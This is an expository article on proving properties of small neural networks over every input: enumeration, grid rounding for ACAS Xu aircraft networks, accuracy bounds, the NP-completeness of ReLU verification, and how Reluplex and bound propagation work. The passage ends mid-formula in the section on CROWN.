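# Exhaustive Verification of Small Neural Networks over Finite Input Domains

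## What it means to check a network on every input

A neural network computes a function by multiplying a list of input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adding up the results, applying a simple nonlinear step, and repeating this over several layers to produce an output. Training sets the weights from examples, so nobody specifies in advance what the network will do with an input outside the training set. Engineers usually test it by running it on some held-out inputs and counting the mistakes.

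Exhaustive verification means proving that a precise statement about a network's outputs is true for every input in a stated set. Researchers can do this today for networks that are small or that take few inputs. Some of these networks have a practical purpose, such as the ACAS Xu networks, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Others are toy networks that researchers train to study the proofs themselves.

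### Testing and proving

Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such integers, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treated the circuit as a black box could therefore test only a negligible share of the possible inputs, and might miss whole classes of awkward cases.

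The "never" needs a qualification, because running a program on every possible input is a proof if there are finitely many of them, as the programming essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. The problem with testing Dijkstra's multiplier this way was the computing time. A single failing input refutes a claim about all inputs, whether it turns up in a small sample or in a full run. But if no input fails, only a full run proves the claim, because a sample leaves some inputs untried.

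*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) gives an example of this difference in a very small model. The model's task was to label each value in a short list with the number of times it occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] should give [2, 1, 2, 1]. It got every list in its sampled test set right, but for a list of seven 4s it returned 6 at every position. Although its internal count reached seven, it could not output 7 because no training example had required that answer.

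There are 6 + 6² + … + 6⁷ = 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, few enough to run a model on every one. Lee and colleagues did this with a second model of the same design, and it got 42 wrong. A random sample of 2,000 lists would miss all 42 about 78% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding at least one would require around 24,000 draws. After the researchers added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models answered all 335,922 lists correctly. This result doesn't establish whether they would answer longer lists correctly.

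### Networks, properties and verifiers

Most of the networks in this field are feed-forward, which means that values pass through the layers in one direction. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey, layer i turns the values zᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it into

zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where Wᵢ is a table of weights and bᵢ a list of constants. ReLU is the function max(0, x), which the layer applies to each number separately. It is linear on each side of zero. The input is z₀, and the whole network f is what results from applying the layers one after another (the last one often without its ReLU).

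*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output that always returns its input unchanged. The formula ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) describes one such network. Checking two cases proves that its output equals its input for every real x, an infinite domain that no number of sample runs could cover. If x is zero or more, the second term is zero and the first is x. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the second is −x, so subtracting it gives x.

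A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, takes in a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs a score for every possible next or answer token, and its prediction is the token with the highest score.

A property, or specification, is a precise statement of what the network must output for every input in a given set. Liu and colleagues write it as "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y", where X is the input domain. In an aircraft property, X might contain every situation in which a nearby intruder approaches from the left, and Y every output in which the recommended turn is "strong right". A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y.

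A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property that is false. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many sound verifiers are incomplete because they save time by computing a set larger than the true set of possible outputs. If even the larger set fits inside Y, the property holds. If part of it lies outside Y, the property may or may not hold, and the verifier cannot determine which. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for a network in exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the deployed network, which rounds its calculations.

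A verification tool may run out of time before it reaches a verdict. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a yearly contest in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict of "holds" or "violated", gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. The organisers generally do not know the right answer beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that returned "violated" must prove it with a counterexample, because the organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, while a verdict of "holds" has no such quick check.

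A proof is only as good as the property it proves. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* accidentally illustrates this with a formal specification for a routine that finds the element before x in a list. The specification rejects the correct answer on the list [a, r, x, r], but it looks reasonable, and the error was found only during a final check of the essay.

### How many inputs there are

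Enumeration means running the network on every input in a finite domain, and whether this is feasible depends mostly on the domain's size. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, study networks that add two numbers modulo 59, meaning they keep only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Each number can take 59 values, so there are 59² = 3,481 pairs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, train small transformers to pick the largest of four tokens, each an integer from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. Four tokens was the longest sequence length for which they could feasibly run every case, and a fifth would raise the count to over a billion.

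In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) examine an aircraft controller with five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. They round the inputs to the nearest point on a grid with 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed, which gives 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. They evaluated their smaller network, which has five hidden layers of 50 neurons, on every point in 0.384 seconds, or about 2.2 million inputs a second.

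Even without the grid, those five inputs can take only finitely many values on a computer. The common 32-bit format for fractional numbers has 2³² − 2²⁴ finite values. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025) tests all of them to measure the errors that software libraries make in one-input functions such as the sine, so its figures for those functions are true maxima. Functions of two inputs, such as powers, have up to 2⁶⁴ input pairs, which is too many to test, so for these the paper reports the largest error found so far by searching. Five 32-bit inputs have about 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, far too many to check individually.

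Images and text have far larger input domains. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, has 784 pixels with 256 possible levels each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, about the length of one short sentence.

| Domain | Inputs | Time at 2.2 million inputs a second |
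|---|---|---|
| Pairs for addition modulo 59 | 3,481 | 0.002 seconds |
| Grid points for the aircraft controller | 860,672 | 0.4 seconds |
| Four-token sequences, 64 possible tokens | 16,777,216 | 8 seconds |
| One 32-bit number | about 4.3 × 10⁹ | half an hour |
| Two 32-bit numbers | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 260,000 years |
| Five 32-bit numbers | about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 2 × 10³⁴ years |
| Ten-token texts, 100,000 possible tokens | 10⁵⁰ | 1.4 × 10³⁶ years |
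| Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels | about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | about 10¹⁸⁷⁴ years |

The times in every row assume the speed of Jia and Rinard's smaller network. They are too low at the bottom of the table, because a language model takes far longer per input. A computer a million times faster would check every pair of 32-bit numbers in about three months, but it would still need 10²⁸ years to check every combination of five 32-bit numbers.

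Real vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens. *Sable* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs that a server ran a language model exactly, reports running two Qwen3 models on all 151,936 one-token prompts to look for inputs on which the proof scheme's arithmetic is undefined. It found none in these prompts or in a much larger body of ordinary text, but it notes that such inputs may still exist and that an adversary could search for them. Extending the check to every two-token prompt would mean covering about 23 billion more inputs.

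A network can be proved correct on every input even when there are too many inputs to run. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) certified 12 small networks whose weights a language model had written directly from a plain-language description. For one that does arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, they ran all 327,680 inputs in 4.5 seconds. Another applies the Luhn checksum, which catches typing errors in card numbers, to strings of 16 digits. Running its 10¹⁶ possible inputs would take about 140 years at the speed in the table. They verified all of them in 0.1 seconds by tracking only the 145 distinct states that the network's running totals can take.

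These certificates cover only inputs in the stated domain, and a network's output doesn't show whether its input was in that domain. For example, the day-of-the-week network that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified for the years 1600 to 2399 returns a weekday even for a date that does not exist. Their shortest-path network returns 4,096 for every distance above 4,096.

### Whole-domain, local and average claims

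People call a network "verified" on the strength of claims that differ a good deal, and it is worth keeping three of them apart.

Checking a network on every input can mean proving that a property holds at every point of a domain covering all the situations of interest. Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that an aircraft network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away. Such a claim may still be weak if the property is easy to satisfy.

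A network is locally robust at a given input if its answer stays the same for all small changes to that input. Formally, this is a property like any other, with X as the set of inputs within some distance ε of the chosen point, but X covers very little of the input domain. Suppose someone proves that a digit classifier's answer stays the same under any change of up to 8 grey levels in each pixel of one image. The proof covers at most 17⁷⁸⁴ images, or around 10⁹⁶⁵, which is far too many to enumerate but only about one part in 10⁹²³ of all possible images. Repeating the proof for a million images would hardly change that fraction. The fraction makes local robustness look worse than it is, because nearly all of the remaining images are noise that no one will ever feed to the classifier. But new handwritten digits also fall outside the proved regions, so the classifier's answers to them are unverified.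 Local robustness also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. A network that labelled every image "7" would be perfectly robust, unless the property also names the correct label, as the version in Liu and colleagues does.

An accuracy bound is a proved lower limit on the share of inputs that the network answers correctly. In Gross and colleagues' definition, the network scores 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and the bound is a number b such that the mean score over the whole domain, with every input weighted equally, is proved to be at least b. Ordinary test accuracy estimates the same mean from a sample. The bound is certain, but it applies only to the average. An accuracy of at least 99.9% over the 16,777,216 four-token sequences allows up to 16,777 wrong answers and doesn't identify which inputs produce them.

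Full enumeration proves that the counting model with 42 errors is correct on 99.99% of its domain, but the property "every answer is correct" is still false for it. The accuracy figure is the more informative of the two results if lists with six or seven equal values are rare and harmless, but it is nearly useless if someone can choose inputs to cause trouble. An accuracy bound can also be valid but vacuous, as "at least 0%" is for every network.

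### Three ways to cover a domain

Dijkstra concluded from his 10,000-year figure that a convincing demonstration has to use the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Of the three approaches to proving things about small networks, only enumeration does not use the network's structure, and it works whenever the domain is finite and small enough to run through. A complete verifier searches the network's internal cases instead of its inputs, splitting on which ReLUs are on and which are off. Within each case the network is a linear function, so a solver can handle all the inputs there together. A compact proof uses knowledge of what the trained weights do to bound the network's performance over the whole domain with less computation than enumeration, but the bound is usually below the true accuracy.

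## Running the network on each input in turn

Enumeration can check a property of the form "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y". A program runs the network on every input in X, in batches, and checks whether each output is in Y. It stops at the first counterexample. If it checks every input without finding one, it has proved the property. This method is sound and complete whenever X is finite, but it may take too long to be practical.

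The total running time is the number of inputs in X multiplied by the time one run takes. The network's architecture affects only the time per run. Jia and Rinard give the example of continuous-depth networks, which compute their output by solving a differential equation. Adapting a verifier that analyses internal calculations to such a network takes a lot of work, but the enumeration loop needs no changes.

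A program can check many properties in one pass over the inputs by computing each output once and testing it against every property. This takes little more time than checking one property, because computing the outputs accounts for nearly all the running time. If the program stores the outputs, it can also check properties that compare two inputs, such as "mirror-image encounters get mirror-image advice", without running the network again.

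A verifier that can only run a network can't, in the worst case, do better than running it on every input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states a lower bound in which the number of runs must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. If a verifier has run the network on every input except one and all the answers were right, some other network gives the same answers on those inputs and a wrong answer on the last. The runs so far can't distinguish the two networks.

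Inspecting a network's weights can reduce the number of inputs to run. One of the networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified looks up the route for a 32-bit address, so it has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. The weights attached to 12 of the 32 bits are all zero, and the routing table that defines the right answers ignores those bits too. Running the network on the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of the other 20 bits was therefore enough to check every address, and it took 23 seconds.

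Running the network on each input sometimes finishes when a more sophisticated method does not. Lee and colleagues used a general-purpose logic solver to check a small program that labels each value in a list with the number of distinct values that occur as often as it does. The solver took 5,923 seconds to rule out errors on all 6⁶ = 46,656 lists of length six, equivalent to about eight lists a second. For lists of length seven, it had not finished after eight hours, so they ran the program on all 279,936 lists and found no mistakes.

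### Rounding the inputs to a grid

The ACAS Xu networks take real-valued inputs, so a program can't list them all. Jia and Rinard made the domain finite by putting a rounding layer in front of the network. If f is the original network and q is a function that moves any input to the nearest point of a fixed grid, the new network is

f^q(x) = f(q(x))

For an input with evenly spaced levels, q subtracts an offset, divides by the step size, rounds to the nearest whole number, then multiplies by the step size and adds the offset back. The new network therefore gives the same output for every input in a cell, the set of inputs that round to the same grid point. For example, the grid angles are 9 degrees apart, so an intruder at 13 degrees produces the same output as one at 9 degrees. One run checks a whole cell, so a finite number of runs checks every real-valued input.

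The grid comes from a large table that engineers computed by dynamic programming and then trained networks to approximate. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes this table, which scores each of five possible advisories at each point of a grid of encounters. Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which network to use, and the other five are that network's inputs. In Jia and Rinard's table, the levels of these five inputs combine into the 860,672 grid points counted earlier. The rounding layer uses the table's grid, so it leaves the inputs on which the network was trained unchanged. Jia and Rinard could therefore add it to a finished network without retraining, and it slowed the network by about 2%.

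They trained two networks and chose a property that many verifiers are slow to check. The property requires a network to advise "strong left" when a nearby intruder is in a certain position, even if the previous advisory was "weak right". For comparison, they also ran ReluVal, a verifier that analyses a network's internal calculations.

| Method | Small network (5 layers of 50 neurons) | Large network (7 layers of 100 neurons) |
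|---|---|---|
| Enumeration, the property's 60 grid points | 0.002 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 grid points | 0.384 seconds | 0.866 seconds |
| ReluVal | 0.622 seconds | 171.239 seconds |

The large network has nearly six times as many weights as the small one. Enumerating the whole grid took 2.3 times as long for the large network as for the small one, while ReluVal took 275 times as long. ReluVal ran on several processor cores and the enumeration on one, but ReluVal had to check a harder claim, which covered the network without its rounding layer at every real-valued input in the property's range. Jia and Rinard report these times without saying whether the property held. Their results section also gives the required advisory as "weak right", which is probably a mistake.

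The 60 points are those inside the property's range: 5 distances, 2 bearings, 1 heading, 2 speeds for the aircraft itself and 3 for the intruder. Jia and Rinard's definition requires more, because it includes every grid point to which some input in the range rounds. The range extends to a bearing of −0.4 radians, which is closer to the grid bearing of −0.471 than to the one at −0.314. An aircraft with the rounding layer would therefore use −0.471 for some encounters that the property covers, although that bearing is outside the range. Including it adds at least 30 points to the check. The full pass over the grid already computes the outputs at these points, so they are easy to add, but anyone who copies the method should select every grid point whose cell overlaps the range.

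### What the rounded network's proof covers

The proof is about f^q, so it applies to an aircraft only if the aircraft also runs the rounding layer. Jia and Rinard argue that rounding is accurate enough because the original system also used the table's scores at the nearest grid point. But in Julian and colleagues' simulations, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, which they attribute to its smooth interpolation between grid points. A rounding layer removes that interpolation. Some of its cells are also large enough to shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which is about 4,400 feet sideways at a distance of 56,000 feet.

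A finer grid would help. Doubling the number of levels for each of the five inputs would give 32 times as many points, or 27.5 million. The small network could process them in about 12 seconds.

Because its sensors are imprecise, the full ACAS Xu system combines runs on several possible encounter states. It gives each state a weight and picks the advisory with the highest weighted sum of scores. If "strong left" has the highest score in every state, it also has the highest sum, as long as no weight is negative. If some of the states lie outside the property's range, the proof doesn't determine which advisory the pilot gets.

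Jia and Rinard trained their own networks because the developers of the original 45 could not release the training data or code, for regulatory reasons. They generated a table with HorizontalCAS, an open-source simplification, which they extended from three inputs to five. The other published ACAS Xu properties concern inputs outside this table's range. One applies only when the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, while the grid stops at 200. The study therefore shows that enumeration is fast for networks of this kind, but it does not verify the original ones.

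Enumeration runs the real program, so its results include that program's arithmetic errors. But another processor may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different sum. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a condition that prevents this in 32-bit arithmetic. If all the terms in a neuron's sum are whole multiples of the same power of two, and their absolute values add up to at most 2²⁴ times that power, no addition needs rounding, whatever the order. Their networks mostly meet this condition because a language model wrote them with small whole numbers or short binary fractions as weights. Trained weights rarely have this form.

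### How many answers can still be wrong

Jia and Rinard also compared each network with the table over the whole grid. The small network's highest-scoring advisory matched the table's at 96.87% of the points and the large network's at 98.54%, which leaves about 26,900 and 12,600 points of disagreement. The property concerns only 60 points, or 0.007% of the grid, so a network can satisfy it and still give the wrong advisory at thousands of other points.

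An average over the grid also doesn't show where the errors are. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the original networks with the ACAS Xu tables point by point. The networks agreed with the table at 92% to 99% of the points where the advisory was "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of the points where the advisory was to turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% agreement on turns. The two papers may have used different tables, since Julian and colleagues describe 120 million grid points in total and Boniol and colleagues describe five tables of about 90 million each. Even so, wrong answers are most dangerous where a turn is needed, and a single accuracy figure would mostly reflect the much larger region where no turn is needed.

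### Each extra input multiplies the work

Suppose that every input has 40 levels and that a network processes 2.2 million points a second, as Jia and Rinard's small one did.

| Number of inputs | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| 4 | 2.56 million | 1.2 seconds |
| 5 | 102 million | 47 seconds |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 31 minutes |
| 7 | 164 billion | 21 hours |
| 8 | 6.6 trillion | 5 weeks |
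| 9 | 262 trillion | 4 years |
| 10 | 10,500 trillion | 150 years |

A thousand machines working in parallel would offset the work added by fewer than two extra inputs. If some inputs are strongly correlated, Jia and Rinard suggest rounding them together so that the grid can leave out combinations that never occur.

Running every input is still feasible for collision avoidance. At this speed a network could process all 120 million points of Julian and colleagues' table in under a minute. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) estimate in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that a grid for the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, which would take nine minutes. A network that represented the full specification well would probably be larger and slower, but even if it were a hundred times slower, it would take less than a day.

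### Errors that sampling missed

Lee and colleagues' best sorting program sorted every list in its sampled test correctly. They then ran five models of that design on all 19,530 lists of one to six values drawn from five symbols, and each model got between 4 and 20 of them wrong. Exact counts are useful for judging repairs. Adding training examples with many repeated values had fixed the counting models, but the same change raised the sorting models' average from 11 errors to 48. After about 30 retraining runs with various mixtures of examples, the researchers had one sorting model with no errors.

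Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often sampling fails. They altered single weights in networks they had already proved exact, and 567 of the altered networks gave at least one wrong answer. Random tests of 20,000 inputs missed 42 of these, or 7.4%, while the proof methods caught all 567.

They also enumerated whole games instead of single inputs. Their tic-tac-toe network gives its top score to more than one move in 33 of the 694 positions they examined, so they followed every tied move against every possible reply. This produced 1,264 games, and the network lost none of them.

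### Why keep a network that a table could replace?

Anyone who can run a network on every grid point can also store the outputs in a table and discard the network, since the table would give the same advisories. For collision avoidance, it is even simpler to keep the original table and never train a network.

Julian and colleagues trained networks to save storage. Their table has 120 million points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, and takes up more than 2 GB. That is too much for existing certified aircraft computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. They thought anything below 120 MB would do, and their networks need 2.4 MB. Even with 100 MB, a decision tree, which stores a sequence of threshold tests on the inputs, gave a different advisory from the table at more than 6% of the points.

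Christensen and colleagues combine a network with a table in a design called a safety net. They run the network on every grid point and store each point where it is wrong, along with the correct advisory. In use, the system looks in this small table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The combined system is correct at every grid point however bad the network is, although inputs between grid points still need rounding. They built a safety net for horizontal manoeuvres, with 40 networks covering 53,792 points each, and another for vertical manoeuvres, with 9 networks covering 4,053,465 points each. The networks were right at an average of 99.65% and 97.77% of the points, respectively. The finished systems take up 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB, which they compare with at least 4 GiB for a system that uses only tables.

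The 4 GiB figure is for the real ACAS X system, while these safety nets are for simplified versions of it, so the comparison is misleading. The horizontal version has only 2.15 million grid points. A plain table of advisories in grid order, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal version and about 35 MiB for the vertical one. Both tables are smaller than the safety nets. In the horizontal system the networks alone take 3.22 MiB, and the vertical system uses about 280 bytes for each stored point. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to 20 MiB, but the table would also shrink to about 17 MiB if each advisory were stored in half a byte. A table would therefore be the better choice for these two systems.

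Boniol and colleagues make the same case for the real ACAS Xu tables. They convert each table into a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input in which identical parts are stored only once. Because neighbouring encounters usually have the same advisory, the graph has many identical parts, and the five tables shrink from 944 MB each to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, or about 12 MB in all. The researchers ran the resulting program on every table entry and confirmed that it gives exactly the original advisory. On a desktop computer it took 0.45 microseconds per query on average, compared with 1.58 for the networks.

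The diagrams are larger than the networks but far below Julian and colleagues' limit of 120 MB, so saving storage is no longer enough reason to use a network that only has to return an advisory. The diagrams don't include the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to weigh several possible encounter states against each other and to handle more than one intruder. Boniol and colleagues expect that including them would make the diagrams much larger. A network supplies the scores in 2.4 MB and also interpolates smoothly between grid points. Jia and Rinard's version loses this interpolation because it has a rounding layer in front, so the main reason to use it is that it supplies the scores.

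## How complete verifiers search activation patterns instead of inputs

A complete verifier can check the original network at every real-valued input in a range without Jia and Rinard's grid, because it works through the network's activation patterns instead of its inputs.

### From infinitely many inputs to finitely many cases

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has one input and two hidden neurons. If x is positive, the first neuron is on (it passes its value through unchanged) and the second is off (it outputs zero), so the output is x. If x is negative, the first neuron is off and the second is on, so the output is −x. The network therefore computes the absolute value of x.

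An activation pattern records which ReLUs are on and which are off. Within one pattern, every ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero. Both operations are linear, as is everything else in the network, so the output is a linear function of the inputs. The condition that a given ReLU is on is also a linear inequality in the inputs. If the property consists of linear inequalities too, as the aircraft properties do, searching for a counterexample within one pattern means looking for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. This is a linear program, and known algorithms either find a solution or prove that there is none, in time polynomial in the size of the list.

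A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns, so a question about infinitely many inputs can be answered by solving at most 2ⁿ linear programs. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns. Its five 32-bit inputs have only about 10⁴⁸ combinations, so solving every linear program would take longer than running the network on every combination.

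Most patterns never occur. In the absolute-value network, the two neurons can agree only at x = 0. The number of patterns that do occur depends heavily on the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) states that the number of linear pieces grows no faster than n^(hd) for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each. For an ACAS Xu network, n^(hd) is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

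Typical networks have far fewer pieces than that. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that a network with random starting weights has, on average, no more patterns than its number of neurons raised to the power of its number of inputs. In their experiments, the count stayed close to this limit during training. For 300 neurons and five inputs, the limit is 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion. Solving one linear program per pattern, at a thousand a second, would take 77 years, so a practical verifier also has to check large groups of patterns at once.

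### Verification is NP-complete

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

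Katz and colleagues argued for this by translating a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or r", some of whose terms may be negated, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to evaluate a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

This equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all are 0. For a negated term, the network uses 1 − p in place of p. The results for m clauses add up to m exactly when every clause is satisfied. A complete verifier that checks whether the sum is always less than m therefore decides whether the formula has a solution.

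The network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction must also rule out fractional values, and the original proof has a gap at this step. Katz and colleagues added neurons that compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They intended this to keep x near 0 or 1, but x = 0.5 gives 0, which meets the requirement. Requiring exactly ε would close the gap, since only x = 0 and x = 1 produce it.

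Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of Katz and colleagues' proof and repaired them in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022). One half has to show that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Katz and colleagues used a counterexample as the proposed solution, but did not show that at least one counterexample has a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used an activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU and can be checked with a single linear program. They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

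Every known complete verifier therefore takes exponential time on some networks. Unless another widely believed conjecture is false, a property that holds may also have no short proof, whereas a single counterexample is enough to disprove one that fails. But NP-completeness describes how the time grows across all possible networks, so a verifier can still be quick on a particular one. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, Sälzer and Lange's argument gives a polynomial-time method, because the number of activation patterns is then limited too.

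Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not make verification easy in the worst case, so the difficulty does not depend on finely balanced weights. The proof turns a formula with m clauses into a network whose maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. In the formulas it uses, either all the clauses can be satisfied together or every assignment fails at least a tenth of them, so the maximum outputs of the two kinds of network differ by at least m/30.

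Soltanalian then adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. Changing the answer would require shifting the output by m/60, while the noise shifts it by less than m/100 on average. The noisy network therefore almost always keeps the original answer. So no complete verifier can have polynomial average running time on every network with such noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. The theorem concerns networks that an adversary designed before the noise was added, so it doesn't show whether ordinary trained networks are hard to verify.

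Complete verification can still be hard when a network has few inputs. Froese and colleagues proved that enumerating the linear pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that 3-SAT takes exponential time). Each extra input multiplies the work of checking a grid with 40 levels per input by 40, but in the worst case it multiplies a complete verifier's work by a power of the network's width.

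### Reluplex repairs first and splits later

The obvious way to search the patterns is to split on one ReLU after another until each is fixed as on or off, then solve the resulting linear programs. Katz and colleagues designed their verifier, Reluplex, to delay these splits as long as possible. The name combines ReLU with simplex, a classic algorithm for solving linear programs.

Simplex starts with a guess at the value of every variable, then corrects the variables that lie outside their permitted ranges. Some variables are free to change, and equations determine the others from them. An update changes the value of a free variable. To correct a determined variable, simplex first performs a pivot, which rearranges the equations so that this variable becomes free and one of the free variables becomes determined. If a variable is out of range and no free variable can change to bring it closer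 to its range, the linear program has no solution.

Linear equations can't express a ReLU, so Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, b for its value before the ReLU and f for its value after. Linear equations connect b to the previous layer and f to the next one. Reluplex can temporarily violate the remaining condition, f = ReLU(b), and repair the violation later.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this by searching for an input between 0 and 1 that produces an output between 0.5 and 1. Their equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. They describe the network as one that returns its input unchanged, but because the equations add the two hidden neurons instead of subtracting one from the other, they define the absolute-value network. The two networks give the same output for inputs between 0 and 1. The search starts with every variable at 0.

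| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y differs from f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ differs from ReLU(b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ differs from x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ differs from −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

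The search ends at x = 0.5 and y = 0.5 without having to fix either neuron as on or off. If the property had been "the output is always below 0.5", this input would be a counterexample.

Repairs alone can't show that no counterexample exists, because fixing one ReLU may break another, and the cycle may never end. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU. In the experiments, when a ReLU's count reached five, Reluplex split the problem into two cases, b ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0. In each case that ReLU is linear, so it can't break again. The limit guarantees that the search ends, and it concentrates the splits on the ReLUs that need repeated repair.

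Reluplex also tightens the ranges of variables as it searches. In the absolute-value network, a split that requires x ≥ 0 gives b₂ = −x ≤ 0, so the second neuron must be off and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest this way. For their main aircraft properties, in networks with 300 ReLUs, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69 splits.

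If tightening a range puts its lower limit above its upper limit, the current case is impossible and Reluplex abandons it. Reluplex can also identify which split caused the contradiction. If the search is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, Reluplex undoes the eighth, seventh and sixth at once instead of trying the alternatives to each.

### What bounds can prove, with and without a split

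Later verifiers rely mainly on tight ranges for each neuron's value. Bound propagation computes these ranges layer by layer, giving lower and upper limits that are guaranteed to hold for all inputs in a region. Suppose a verifier must prove that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1.

The simplest kind of bound propagation records one interval for each neuron. Both neurons have values between −1 and 1 before their ReLUs and between 0 and 1 after them. Adding the two output intervals puts y between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is valid but too loose to prove the property. The neurons can't both output 1 for the same input, because the first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, but separate intervals don't record this.

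Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs between 0 and 1, and the second has a value between −1 and 0 before its ReLU, so it outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the same calculation applies with the neurons swapped. Together, the two cases prove the property for every real number in the range.

A better kind of bound proves it without a split. CROWN, the method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), limits each neuron by linear functions instead of fixed numbers, so it keeps track of how neurons depend on the same inputs. If z is a neuron's value before its ReLU, and z lies between l and u with l negative and u positive, then

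αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

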